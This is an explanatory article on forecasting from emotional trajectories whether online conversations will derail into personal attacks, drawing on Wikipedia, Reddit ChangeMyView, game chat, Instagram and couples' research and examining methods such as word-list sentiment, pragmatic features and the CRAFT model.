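# Predicting from emotion and tone when a conversation will turn hostile or reach a crisis

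## What it means to forecast a conversation from its emotional course

Conversational forecasting means predicting, during a conversation, whether a particular event will occur in it, such as a personal attack, a breakdown in cooperation or a mental health emergency. The field belongs to natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and draws on the psychology of emotion. Researchers usually study text, such as disputes between Wikipedia editors, debates on Reddit, threads on software forums, messages to crisis text lines and, more recently, long conversations with AI chatbots.

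Forecasting means predicting an event before it appears in the text, whereas detection recognises it afterwards. A filter that finds insults is a detector, and the harm may be done by the time it finds one. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2019) argued in *Trouble on the Horizon* that human moderators need notice before that point. They wanted to forecast derailment, which happens when a so far civil conversation turns into a personal attack or other hostile behaviour. Many of the warning signs that researchers have tried are emotional, such as messages that grow angrier or sadder as the exchange goes on.

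In an invented example, Marta and Joel look after a walking club's website. Marta thanks Joel for updating the page on a coastal path and asks why the distance has changed. Joel replies that he walked it with a GPS and that the page is now right. Marta writes that the old figure came from the official map and that she would have liked him to ask first. "You would have said no," Joel answers. "You always do." Marta stiffly asks him to upload the GPS track. Joel says he is tired of having to prove everything to her.

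Nobody has insulted anybody yet. Some readers would start to worry at the third message, where the first complaint appears, and others at the fourth, where Joel switches from talking about the path to talking about Marta. The fifth is milder, and a reader could reasonably think the quarrel was cooling. A forecasting system has to make the same judgment after each message, using only numbers.

### Scoring a turn

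A turn is one person's uninterrupted contribution, such as a single message. Its affect is the emotion or mood it expresses, as a person or a program judges it. Its valence is a number for how positive or negative that emotion is. On a scale from −1 to +1, the six messages above might receive valences of 0.2, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. Psychologists often add a second number, arousal, for how agitated or sluggish the emotion is. Fury and despair both have low valence, but only fury has high arousal.

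The simplest way to get such scores is a word list. *Emotion Dynamics in Movie Dialogues* (Hipson and Mohammad, 2021) used a list of about twenty thousand English words, each with a valence between 0 and 1. "Nice" has 0.93, which is 0.86 on the scale from −1 to +1. A program averages the valences of all the listed words in a passage. It ignores the neighbouring words, so "nice" counts for just as much in "that was not nice". Such errors matter little over a long text, where they can cancel out, but a single turn has too few words for that. In the film scripts studied, the average turn held 3.27 listed words, and Hipson and Mohammad averaged over ten such words at a time, or about three turns.

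Other methods assess the whole sentence. Researchers can train a classifier on examples that people have labelled, or prompt a large language model, in plain words, to rate the message. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025), in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion*, consider both more accurate than word lists for judging the anger in one utterance in real time. They consider word lists good enough for trends across large collections, such as a decade of tweets.

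The accuracy of the scores depends partly on whose judgement they are compared with. In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli* (2025), GPT-4o's valence ratings of emotional pictures correlated at 0.89 with those of human raters, where 1 would be a perfect match. The results for single words were similar, though the model's answers varied less than people's. In *UKP_Psycontrol at SemEval-2026 Task 2*, Hryhoryeva, Zurinaga and colleagues (2026) took on a harder test, scoring short texts by American service workers who had rated their own mood at the time of writing. Their prompted GPT-5 reached 0.667 for valence, against 0.557 for a simpler model built on BERT, an older language model.

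Pictures and diary-like texts differ, so the gap between 0.89 and 0.667 is only a rough guide. One would expect some gap, though, since a reader has only the words and people do not write down everything they feel. Wahle and colleagues call language "only an indirect trace" of inner states, and advise against using software to determine one person's exact mental state from an utterance. The −0.5 for Joel's last message is a judgement about the message, and Joel himself may be furious or just worn out.

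### From single turns to a trajectory

The affective trajectory of a conversation is the sequence of affect scores over its turns. Its properties are level (the mean), slope (how fast the scores rise or fall), variability, and persistence (how long a mood lasts). Marta and Joel's six scores add up to −0.8, so their mean is −0.13.

The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the six points. To find it, number the turns from 1 to 6, so that the midpoint is 3.5. Multiply each valence by its turn's distance from the midpoint, counting earlier turns as negative, and add up the products, which gives −2.3. Then divide by the sum of the squared distances, 17.5. The result is −0.13 per turn. (That it matches the mean is a coincidence.)

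Reversing the same scores, so that they rise from −0.5 to 0.2, gives a conversation that starts badly and ends with thanks. The mean is still −0.13, the standard deviation (the usual measure of variability) is still 0.24, and the longest unbroken run of negative turns is still four. Only the slope changes, to +0.13. A system that used only the mean could not distinguish this reconciliation from the original quarrel.

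The slope can also turn negative early. After the third message it is already −0.15, while the mean is still positive, at 0.07. But with only three points, or even six, a single message can change the slope a lot. If Joel's last message had been an apology with a valence of +0.3, the slope over the whole exchange would have been −0.02, which is practically flat.

People also differ in their usual tone. Hipson and Mohammad calculate a "home base" for each speaker, the range in which that speaker's valence usually lies, and measure how quickly the speaker leaves it and comes back. A valence of −0.3 means more from a cheerful person than from a habitual grumbler, and six messages are far too few to tell which Joel is.

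There is some evidence that the path of past scores holds information that the latest text lacks. In a second task, Hryhoryeva and colleagues predicted how a writer's valence would change from one entry to the next. Forecasts from the previous rating alone correlated at 0.615 with the real changes. A baseline that combined that rating with a numerical representation of the text did worse, at 0.430. Their best system used recent ratings and a few numbers fitted to each writer, without any text, and reached 0.675. Part of the correlation is arithmetic, because someone at the bottom of the scale can only stay there or go up. The writers also supplied the ratings themselves, and nobody was replying to them, so the result may not apply to a quarrel.

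### The forecasting task

*Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) and *Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) define the task in nearly the same way. After every turn, the system estimates P(event | turns so far), the probability that the event will happen later, given the conversation up to that point. It then either raises an alarm or waits for the next turn. Current systems raise the alarm as soon as the estimate exceeds a fixed threshold T, and this moment is the trigger.

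Suppose the estimates for Marta and Joel are 0.10, 0.15, 0.35, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70. The system triggers after the fourth message if the threshold is 0.55, and after the sixth if it is 0.65.

Forecasting is difficult because the system cannot know how long the conversation will last. The attack could come in the next message or ten messages later, or Marta and Joel could log off without one. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil call this the "unknown horizon". Earlier researchers mostly avoided the problem. Some looked only at a fixed stretch, often the opening, and so missed whatever came later. Others assumed they knew in advance when the event would come, which no working system could know.

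Ten invented conversations, half of which end in a personal attack, show how researchers mark a system's performance.

| Conversation | Personal attack | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | in turn 9 | after turn 5 | true positive, 4 turns ahead |
| 2 | in turn 6 | after turn 5 | true positive, 1 turn ahead |
| 3 | in turn 8 | after turn 6 | true positive, 2 turns ahead |
| 4 | in turn 10 | after turn 5 | true positive, 5 turns ahead |
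| 5 | in turn 5 | none | false negative |
| 6 | none | after turn 3 | false positive |
| 7 | none | after turn 6 | false positive |
| 8 | none | none | true negative |
| 9 | none | none | true negative |
| 10 | none | none | true negative |

Recall, which clinical papers call sensitivity, is the share of conversations with the event in which the system raised an alarm in time, here four out of five, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of conversations without the event in which the system raised an alarm, here two out of five, or 40%. A single alarm at any point counts, even if the estimate later falls. Precision, which clinical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of alarms that are right, here four out of six, or 67%. The horizon is the number of turns between the alarm and the event, and it averages three over the four successes. A lower threshold tends to raise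 recall and lengthen the horizon, but also to produce more false alarms.

The base rate is the share of all the conversations a system handles in which the event occurs. It is one half in the table and in the research data of Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, who balanced their data but warned that real derailment is relatively rare. Suppose the same system monitors a forum where 10 conversations in every 1,000 end in an attack. It still catches 8 of the 10, but it also flags 40% of the other 990, which makes 396 false alarms. Only 8 of its 404 alarms are right, so precision falls from 67% to 2%, while recall and the false positive rate stay the same.

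### Emotion, tension and the event

Negative emotion, estimated tension and the event itself are easy to confuse because they occur together in many quarrels. Negative emotion is something people have expressed in the turns so far. Estimated tension is a model's probability that the conversation will derail. In the leading system that Kim and colleagues describe, a language model answers yes or no to whether the conversation will derail, and the estimate comes from the probability of "yes". The system does not measure emotion at any stage. The event is what happens in the end, and labelling it also requires human judgement. Crowdworkers labelled the attacks in the main set of Wikipedia disputes, while on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView the label depends on whether a moderator removed a comment for rudeness.

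Two old friends might argue by text message about an offside goal. Both write in capitals, one calls the other a blind idiot, and then they arrange to watch the next match together. A word list would give the exchange a very low valence, but anyone who knew the pair would put the risk of a real falling-out near zero. An interviewee in *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (2024) made much the same point about a ruder word, which causes no offence among friends but is much more hurtful to a stranger.

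Conversely, a conversation can stay calm and still be hostile. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil reproduce the start of a Wikipedia dispute over the dates of a Belgian political crisis, in which one editor keeps asking for a source and the other keeps dismissing the question. None of these comments is outright offensive, but a reader can feel the tension build, and the dispute ended in a personal attack. The evidence is less in emotional words than in how the editors phrase things. Researchers call such signs pragmatic features, which include hedges, thanks, direct questions and sentences that open with "you", as Joel's did.

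Software can miss subtle hostility and can also flag harmless remarks as hostile. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) examines ChatGPT's mistakes on comments from software projects. The model missed only six toxic comments, which involved subtler forms of toxicity such as arrogance and passive-aggressiveness. It also flagged 100 harmless comments, including "Such a plugin already exists." Six misses by a 2023 model are limited evidence, but they show that a general-purpose model can fail to recognise subtle hostility.

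A tense conversation does not always turn hostile or reach a crisis. Kim and colleagues point out that people may calm each other down or clear up a misunderstanding, such as when a comment that looked sarcastic turns out to be sincere. A calm ending does not prove that an earlier estimate of 60% risk was wrong, because if such estimates are accurate, about four in ten of those conversations should end calmly. The estimates are also hard to check turn by turn. Tran and colleagues note that only the last turn before the outcome has a reliable label, because nothing more can intervene after it.

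### Couples' quarrels

Psychologists were trying to predict outcomes from the emotional course of conversations well before this software existed. John Gottman did the best-known work, studying how couples talk and following up on what became of their relationships. *Marital processes predictive of later dissolution* (1992) covers 73 married couples who were studied in 1983 and again in 1987. The researchers divided them into "regulated" and "nonregulated" couples by a single variable, drawn from a theory of balance in marriage. The nonregulated couples expressed more negative and less positive emotion, and ran a greater risk of dissolution, a broad category that included low satisfaction and thoughts of separating as well as actual separation.

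Gottman, Coan and colleagues (1998), in *Predicting Marital Happiness and Stability from Newlywed Interactions*, tried seven types of model on 130 newlywed couples. They reported 83% accuracy in predicting divorce and stability. Divorce was more likely when the wife opened the discussion negatively, the husband rejected her influence, or one partner failed to calm the other's negative emotion. Most of these predictors concern how the quarrel unfolds more than how intense it is. They found no support for the idea that anger itself is dangerous.

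Figures like this made the work famous, and an even higher one, 94%, is often repeated. The Gottman Institute's *Research FAQ* traces it to another study, from 1992, whose figure was 93.6%, and concedes that the number has become "a source of confusion". To show that such results cannot be luck, the institute calculates how unlikely someone would be to reach 90% accuracy by picking blindly from an urn with 130 balls for couples who stayed married and 17 for couples who divorced. But high accuracy is easy to reach when the outcome is rare. Someone who predicted that all 147 couples would stay together would be right about 130 of them, or 88%.

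The more serious doubt is whether the models work on couples whose data were not used to build them. If researchers try several models on one group of people, some will fit partly by chance. Kim, Capaldi and Crosby (2007), in *Generalizability of Gottman and Colleagues’ Affective Process Models of Couples’ Relationship Outcomes*, applied the 1998 models to 85 new couples and did not replicate the major findings. The woman's negative opening, the man's rejection of her influence and his failure to de-escalate all failed to predict whether the couple stayed together.

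The test was not an exact comparison because its couples came from at-risk backgrounds, some were living together unmarried, and the follow-up lasted only about two and a half years. The Gottman Institute maintains that six of Gottman's seven studies were genuine predictions from hypotheses set in advance, and that other groups have replicated some of them. The 2007 study also found that emotional patterns differed depending on whether the couple was discussing the man's chosen topic or the woman's, which is a difficulty for any forecast from a single conversation.

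## Wikipedia disputes and game chat: does early sentiment predict an attack?

Wikipedia articles have talk pages, where editors discuss what the article should contain. Most of these discussions are civil, but occasionally one editor attacks another. In *Conversations Gone Awry*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018) tried to predict such attacks from only the first two comments, while a moderator could still intervene. They found that polite or blunt phrasing helped somewhat with prediction, but sentiment, the field's usual term for positive and negative emotion in text, helped very little. A later team disputed the finding about sentiment.

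### Choosing the conversations

Only about 1% of Wikipedia comments are antisocial, so a random sample of discussions would have contained few attacks. Zhang and colleagues reconstructed some 50 million conversations from the site's edit history and searched them for candidates using Perspective, a Google service that scores each comment's toxicity from 0 to 1. A conversation was a candidate for the hostile group if a comment after the second scored at least 0.6 and every earlier comment scored below 0.4. In the civil group, every comment had to score below 0.4. The attacker also had to have written either the opening comment or the first reply, which excluded passing vandals.

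Three crowdworkers then read each of 3,218 possibly hostile conversations and judged whether the last comment was a personal attack, and against whom. The researchers kept only the 435 in which all three saw an attack on someone else in the conversation. They preferred losing some real attacks to including doubtful ones, such as a remark about documenting things "however ridiculous we find them", which could be an insult or just a statement of policy. In a second job, crowdworkers looked for rudeness before the attack and throughout the civil conversations, which led the researchers to drop another 30 pairs. The researchers also added 232 attacks that they had checked themselves.

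Some subjects, such as politics and religion, attract more attacks than others, so a program could predict attacks well just by recognising the subject. To prevent this, the researchers matched each hostile conversation with a civil one from the same talk page, as close to it in time as possible. The resulting collection had 1,270 conversations, or about 635 pairs, averaging 4.6 comments each. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil later enlarged it to 4,188 conversations, concentrating on longer ones because short ones were overrepresented in the original.

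### Polite and blunt openings

Two of the conversations concern the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident, the deaths of nine Soviet hikers in 1959. In one, an editor asks why the article leaves out a supposed clash with a foreign intelligence group, and another editor replies by asking whether they should really use a bad source just because it exists. In the other, an editor questions whether a newspaper is a reliable source, softening the point with "it seems" and "I don't think", and gets a direct answer. Only one of the two conversations ended in a personal attack. Neither opening contains an insult, but the blunt questions in the first are the kind of sign Zhang and colleagues wanted a program to detect.

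They used two groups of pragmatic features. The first covers signs of politeness, such as greetings and "please", and signs of bluntness, such as direct questions.

The second group describes what a commenter is trying to get from the other person. The researchers assumed that comments with the same purpose tend to receive similar replies. A program picked out common phrasings, regardless of topic, from a separate collection of talk pages and recorded which phrasings appeared in the replies to each. It then grouped phrasings that drew similar replies. The researchers named the six resulting types of prompt factual check, moderation, coordination, casual remark, action statement and opinion. "Let me know if you agree" is an example of coordination.

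Direct questions and sentences starting with "you" were more common in the opening comments of conversations that ended in an attack. Conversations that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks, a hedge or an attempt to coordinate work. Replies in hostile conversations contained "you" more often than replies in civil ones, and less often had sentences starting with "I" or "we". Even when the future attacker wrote first, the other editor's reply contained more second-person pronouns than replies in civil conversations, perhaps because that editor was already pushing back.

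### Picking the conversation that ends in an attack

In the main test, a program used the first two comments of each conversation in a pair to predict which conversation would end in an attack. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers used logistic regression, a simple model that gives each feature a weight and adds up the results, and tested it on talk pages left out of the training data.

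| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Editors' experience and anonymity | 51.2% |
| Sentiment word list | 55.4% |
| All words in the comments | 56.7% |
| Perspective's toxicity scores | 60.5% |
| Pragmatic features | 61.6% |
| Pragmatic features and toxicity scores | 64.9% |
| Human volunteers | 72.0% |

With about 635 pairs, the margin of error on each of the program's results is around four percentage points, so the sentiment list probably did better than chance, but not by much. The margin for the human result is wider, at nine points, because the volunteers judged only 100 pairs. Even so, the opening comments seem to contain more warning signs than the program could use. The toxicity scores had an unfair advantage because Perspective had helped to select the data.

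The task is also easier than a moderator's. A moderator sees one conversation at a time, without a similar civil one to compare it with, and can't assume that half of all conversations will turn hostile.

The difference between sentiment and phrasing was greater when the attack came later. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on the 282 pairs in which the first attack came after the fourth comment. The sentiment list and the model that used all the words both fell to chance, while the pragmatic features reached 67.4%. The smaller sample makes it uncertain whether these features worked better on late attacks than on early ones, but in these data, the way two editors first addressed each other clearly still helped predict an attack several comments away.

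### A finer measure of sentiment

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury (2020), in *Using Sentiment Information for Preemptive Detection of Toxic Comments in Online Conversations*, suspected that the measure was the problem. Zhang and colleagues had recorded only whether a comment contained any positive word and whether it contained any negative one. More than 70% of the comments with a negative word also had a positive word, so comments were often marked as both, whether or not an attack followed.

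The new measure combined three word lists to give each word a positive and a negative strength. It treated idioms such as "give up" as single words. For each comment, the program kept the scores of the three most positive and three most negative words, which made twelve numbers for the first two comments. The researchers separately tried a measure of whether each comment was positive or negative overall.

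On the Wikipedia data (1,270 conversations, though they call this the number of pairs), the word scores alone reached 55.7% accuracy, while overall tone reached 50.8%, practically chance. The word scores look clearly better than the 51.3% they got when they reran the old yes-or-no features, but almost the same as the 55.4% Zhang and colleagues had reported for those features. Because the two teams' results for the same features differ by about four points, small differences in accuracy on this data set deserve some caution.

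Adding the word scores to the pragmatic features raised accuracy from 58.6% to 60.5%. The combined model was more accurate in all ten runs, each with a different random split of the data, so the gain appears to be real. But it is small, and 60.5% is below the 61.6% that Zhang and colleagues reported without using sentiment.

The model's weights suggest that one or two strongly negative words were a sign of a coming attack. The most positive word in a comment was a weak sign that the conversation would stay civil, and the third, fourth and fifth most positive words were better ones. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury conclude that a healthy conversation needs many mildly positive words, whereas a few strongly negative ones can spoil it. Their results are correlations, and the words may only reflect a mood that was already there.

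In one of their examples, an editor is sorry to say that mediation has failed and arbitration is the only option left. Another replies that arbitration is "a pretty useless process" in which partisan administrators will have "no problem" with biased edits. The model with only pragmatic features detected the apology and the first-person wording but wrongly predicted that the conversation would stay civil. The editors ended up attacking each other, and one told the other to shut up.

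The word scores led the combined model to correctly predict an attack, because negative words dominate the two comments. In the first comment, "failed" has a negative score of 0.47 and "unbelievable" 0.46. In the second, "worst" has 0.78, "useless" 0.67 and "problem" 0.60. The only strongly positive word in either comment is "pretty", at 0.59. The fourth and fifth most positive words in the first comment, "all" and "think", have positive scores of only 0.04 and 0.02.

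Yet "pretty" here only strengthens "useless", and Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury suggest that such uses help explain why the most positive word is a poor sign of civility. The list also counts "problem" as negative, although the editor wrote "no problem". Both editors are complaining about Wikipedia's procedures, and neither has yet said anything against the other. A count of negative words cannot show whether two people are fed up with the same thing or with each other.

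### Ten messages or three

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury then tried their features on 26,964 chat conversations from a popular video game. The messages were about four words each, and more than a dozen players often wrote at once. Every conversation ended with a message that a player had reported. Moderators had acted on 54% of these reports and ignored the rest. A program had to predict whether the moderators would act, using the ten messages before the reported one. This differs from predicting whether a peaceful chat will turn hostile, because a player had complained in every case.

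Logistic regression scored 50.9% with pragmatic features alone and 57.4% with sentiment added. A recurrent neural network, which reads messages in order and keeps a running summary of them, scored 60.6% without sentiment and 61.7% with it. Always predicting that the moderators would act would have been right about 54% of the time. The best model improved on that by roughly eight points, about one of which came from adding sentiment.

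The researchers then cut the input from ten messages to three. The neural network with sentiment scored 61.8%, almost the same as before. The features that predicted moderation had also clustered near the end, with 12 of the 26 strongest in the last three messages, while signs of a healthy conversation appeared throughout. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury conclude that conversations turn bad quickly and that this cannot be predicted much more than three messages ahead.

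The test is too narrow to show that forecasting systems can generally ignore all but the last few turns, or that a slope in emotion calculated over twenty turns would mostly add noise. Ten of these chat messages contain about 40 words in total, fewer than the 58 in an average Wikipedia comment. With so many players writing at once, some of the ten may have belonged to other conversations. The program also had to predict only the next message, for which recent messages are naturally more useful. On Wikipedia, the first two comments still helped to predict attacks that came after the fourth.

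Earlier messages in game chat may also be useful if they are labeled with who wrote them. Yang, Grenon-Godbout and Rabbany (2023), in *Towards Detecting Contextual Real-Time Toxicity for In-Game Chat*, gave their model as much of the earlier chat as it could hold, with labels for each line's player, team and channel. The model's F1, a score that combines precision and recall, rose from 77.4 to 83.3 in *Rainbow Six Siege* and from 81.9 to 85.1 in *For Honor*, but only from 84.1 to 84.5 in *DOTA 2*. These gains are a reason not to assume that older messages in a game are worthless, but they do not refute the three-message limit for forecasting, because they come from the history and the labels together and the model was detecting toxic lines that players had already written.

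### What the civility filter removes

A more basic reason for caution about the Wikipedia results is that Zhang and colleagues deliberately removed conversations that were hostile before the attack. If Joel had called Marta an idiot halfway through their quarrel over the coastal path, the quarrel could not have entered the data. Without this filter, a program could score well just by detecting that a fight had already started. But the filter also removes much of the open anger that a forecast based on emotion would rely on.

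An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 conversations open angrily and 40 of these end in an attack, compared with 45 of the 900 that open calmly. The risk of an attack is then 40% after an angry opening and 5% after a calm one, so early anger is a strong warning sign. If researchers discard every conversation that opens angrily, 45 attacks remain, and even a perfect detector of early anger would predict them no better than chance, because none of the remaining conversations contain early anger.

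The real filter was less complete. A frustrated or disappointed comment can easily score below 0.4 for toxicity. Some hostility must also have remained below that threshold, since predictions from the toxicity scores of supposedly civil comments were 60.5% accurate. A few open insults got through as well. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury print an exchange in which an editor uses the second comment both to apologise for replacing some bands and to call the other editor an obscene name. The weak sentiment result therefore comes from conversations with most of the open hostility removed, and is little guide to those in which people show their anger.

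Liu, Guberman and colleagues (2018) come close to a direct test in *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram*. They collected 1,134 posts with nearly 31,000 comments, mostly from accounts that seemed to belong to American teenagers. A classifier estimated how hostile each comment was, and the researchers used these estimates to calculate trend features, such as the largest jump in hostility from one comment to the next and the number of comments that seemed at all hostile. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen post with the outcome being predicted above one without it, where guessing would score 0.5.

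In the first task, the model was given only non-hostile comments and had to predict whether a hostile one would follow at least three hours later. Adding the trend features to a word-based model left the AUC unchanged at 0.790. In the second task, the model was also given the first hostile comment and had to predict whether the post would collect ten or more hostile comments or only that one. The trend features raised the AUC from 0.808 to 0.825. The trend therefore helped only after open hostility had appeared, which is consistent with the argument about filtering.

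Other explanations are possible, since the two tasks predict different things. On 494 of the 591 posts that received hostile comments, the first hostile comment came from someone who had not commented on that post before. Earlier friendly comments from other people reveal nothing about such a newcomer. Recent comments also mattered more than the trend. Giving separate weight to the latest comment, which in the second task was the hostile one, raised the AUC to 0.879.

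Sentiment did much better on Wikipedia discussions that nobody had filtered for civility. *A Piece of My Mind* (Wang and Cardie, 2016) compared 3,609 discussions that editors had tagged as disputes with 3,609 others. A program labelled every sentence on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive, then measured how common each label was and how often one followed another, such as negative after neutral. These features alone identified disputes with 71.6% accuracy. A model that also used the discussion's topic and size reached 77.7%, which rose to 80.0% when the program measured sentiment separately in the beginning, middle and end.

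The increase from 77.7% to 80.0% is evidence that the way sentiment changes during a discussion matters, as well as its overall level. But the program read the whole discussion, so it was detecting existing disputes, which should be easier than forecasting them. The researchers had also trained their sentiment model on sentences that people had labelled for agreement and disagreement with other editors, which would help the program detect disputes regardless of what the editors were feeling.

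Sentiment can be a weak predictor even when the data isn't filtered for civil openings. De Kock and Vlachos (2021), in *I Beg to Differ*, studied Wikipedia disputes without that filter, though they left out conversations of more than 50 comments because many were flame wars. They tried to predict which disputes the editors would take to a volunteer mediator. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across different levels of recall. Random guessing scored 0.121, counts of positive and negative words 0.150, and politeness features 0.232.

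De Kock and Vlachos also fitted a straight line to each feature over the conversation, as in the slope calculation for Marta and Joel. Adding the slopes to the averages raised the politeness model's score from 0.232 to 0.275. Greetings show why the slopes helped. A high average went with mediation, perhaps because greetings sound stiff between people who are already arguing, but an increase towards the end went with disputes that the editors settled themselves, possibly because newcomers had joined or people were taking longer to reply. The test set contained only 46 disputes that went to mediation, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. People who ask for a mediator may also be behaving reasonably, so sentiment could predict insults well even if it predicts mediation poorly.

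So the civility filter explains only part of why sentiment predicts attacks poorly, and crude word counts probably explain some of the rest. Features that describe how people address each other have worked better, including in newer models that update their forecast after every comment. In *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting*, Yuan, De Kock and Leckie (2026) had a large language model label sentences with speech acts, the things people do by saying something, such as criticising or complaining. They asked for the act that a listener would perceive, so a sarcastic "you're right" counts as disagreement. They then trained a smaller model to recognise these acts while it learned to forecast derailment.

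On the enlarged Wikipedia collection, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 65.4 to 66.9 out of 100, averaged over training sets of different sizes. The gain is small enough that it could be due to chance. Across several platforms, the speech acts helped most when the model had few training examples or was applied to a site it had not been trained on. They also don't cleanly separate phrasing from emotion, since people usually complain because they are unhappy.

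### Friendly words before a betrayal

In the strategy game Diplomacy, players negotiate alliances in private messages and then all submit their moves at the same moment. Anyone who plans to betray an ally has a strong reason to stay friendly until then. *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015) studied 249 online games with 145,000 messages. It compared alliances that ended in betrayal with lasting alliances of similar length, using only messages from before the last friendly move.

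The future betrayer expressed more positive sentiment than the victim. In one exchange, Austria answers Germany's proposal with "Sounds like a perfect plan!" and then invades. Lasting alliances did not show this imbalance. As the betrayal approached, the betrayer became still more positive but less polite. A model using sentiment, politeness and other features of the messages identified alliances that would end in betrayal with 57% accuracy, against 52% for chance. The signal is weak, but the victims missed it, since they kept helping their betrayers.

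Here the warning sign is a difference in sentiment between the two players. The future attacker is the more cheerful one, so a search for anger would miss it. A system that averaged both players' scores would have lost most of that difference, and one that treated cheerful messages as reassuring would have rated Austria as safe.

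## Reddit's ChangeMyView: models that update after every comment

Zhang and colleagues made one forecast per Wikipedia conversation, from its first two comments. A moderator would rather have one that updates as the conversation continues. In 2019, Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil built CRAFT, the first system to forecast derailment this way. They tested it on Wikipedia disputes and on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, often a controversial one, and ask others to argue against it. Many later researchers have used the same two sources, so their results can be compared to see how much the forecasts have improved and how much they depend on the course of a conversation.

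### Labels from moderators

Srinivasan and colleagues (2019) describe ChangeMyView as a particularly well-moderated community. Its moderators remove comments that break Rule 2, "Don't be rude or hostile to other users", and Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil used these removals as labels. They counted a conversation as derailed if a moderator removed a comment under Rule 2 and the commenter had already taken part in the conversation. As on Wikipedia, the researchers matched each derailed conversation with one that had no such removal. Here, the two conversations were of similar length and under the same post.

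The first collection had 6,842 conversations. Tran and colleagues extended it to 2022 and reached 19,578. They left out conversations with comments deleted for any other reason, because the remaining text no longer matched what the participants had read. (Kim and colleagues give the size of the extended collection as 20,576.)

The labels reflect what moderators act on, but they are less reliable than the Wikipedia ones. If the moderators overlook a rude comment, the conversation counts as calm. Also, nobody checked that the earlier comments were civil. Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2021), in *Dynamic Forecasting of Conversation Derailment*, ran an automatic toxicity detector over the first Reddit collection and found toxic language before the final comment in 31.9% of conversations, against 0.1% on Wikipedia. The Reddit data therefore contain much of the open anger that the Wikipedia filter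 removed. This gives forecasts based on emotion more evidence to use, but some of the successful forecasts on Reddit may only be detecting a fight that had already started.

### How CRAFT makes a forecast

CRAFT is based on chatbot research. A program needs a representation of how the conversation has gone to write a plausible next comment. Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil expected the same representation to help predict an attack. CRAFT stacks two recurrent neural networks.

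The lower network, the comment encoder, processes a comment word by word. After each word it updates a list of numbers, and the list it holds after the last word represents the whole comment. The upper network, the context encoder, works the same way with comments in place of words:

context after comment n = f(context after comment n − 1, encoding of comment n)

The network learns the function f from examples. Because f combines each new comment with a summary of everything before it, a blunt comment followed by a polite one can produce a different result from the same two comments in reverse order.

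Training had two stages. In pre-training, a third network took the context and was trained to generate the next comment. This required no labels, so the researchers could use a million Wikipedia conversations and more than 600,000 from ChangeMyView. They then replaced the third network with a small classifier that converted the context into a probability, and fine-tuned the whole system on the labelled conversations. For a conversation with an attack, the system received every comment before the attack, and the correct answer was 1. For a calm conversation, it received every comment except the last, and the correct answer was 0. Without pre-training, the system did no better than guessing.

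CRAFT updates its estimate of the probability that a conversation will derail after every comment. It flags the conversation if the probability passes a threshold, which the researchers chose using a separate set of conversations. Its accuracy was 66.5% on Wikipedia and 63.4% on Reddit, where guessing would score 50%. A simpler model based on counts of the words in all the comments so far reached about 60% on both. On Reddit, CRAFT flagged 77.5% of the conversations that derailed, but also 50.7% of those that did not.

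When CRAFT correctly forecast an attack, its warning came an average of three comments ahead on Wikipedia and four on Reddit. More than half of these warnings came at least three hours ahead on Wikipedia and at least two hours ahead on Reddit. On Wikipedia, 39% came at least twelve hours ahead, which would give a volunteer moderator time to notice. But a system can also give earlier warnings by raising alarms more readily. One that flagged every conversation after the first comment would give the earliest possible warnings, but they would be useless because they wouldn't distinguish conversations that lead to attacks from those that don't.

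### Does the order of the comments matter?

Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested how much CRAFT relies on the sequence of comments by disabling parts of it.

| Version of CRAFT | Wikipedia | ChangeMyView |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.5% | 63.4% |
| Comments shuffled in training and testing | 65% | 59.5% |
| No context encoder | 64.9% | 57.7% |

Without the context encoder, each new probability depends only on the latest comment. The shuffled version still has all the comments so far, but the researchers randomised their order in pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, so it could not learn from the sequence.

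They also tried a gentler test on the finished system. For each conversation that CRAFT had flagged, they shuffled the comments before the one that triggered the alarm. CRAFT no longer predicted derailment at that point in about a fifth of the Wikipedia cases and 12% of the Reddit ones. Shuffling would never change the prediction of a model that only counts words. The order of the earlier comments therefore affects some of CRAFT's forecasts, but most of the alarms did not depend on it.

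The accuracy figures are less conclusive than they look. Keeping the comments in the correct order raised accuracy by 1.5 points on Wikipedia, but the test set had only about 840 conversations, and each result has a margin of error of around three points. The 3.9-point gain on Reddit looks more solid, but much of it could be due to chance if the 63.4% came from a lucky run and the 59.5% from an ordinary one. When Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard trained CRAFT ten times from different random starting points, its average accuracy was only 64.4% on Wikipedia and 60.5% on Reddit, and the best of the ten runs was close to the published results.

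### What shuffling cannot show about emotion

Even a large, reliable difference would not show that changes in emotion over a conversation matter. Shuffling the comments breaks up a gradual shift from friendliness to anger, but it also separates questions from their answers. In the dispute about the Belgian political crisis, shuffling would hide the pattern of repeated questions and dismissals, even though valence might hardly change from one comment to the next.

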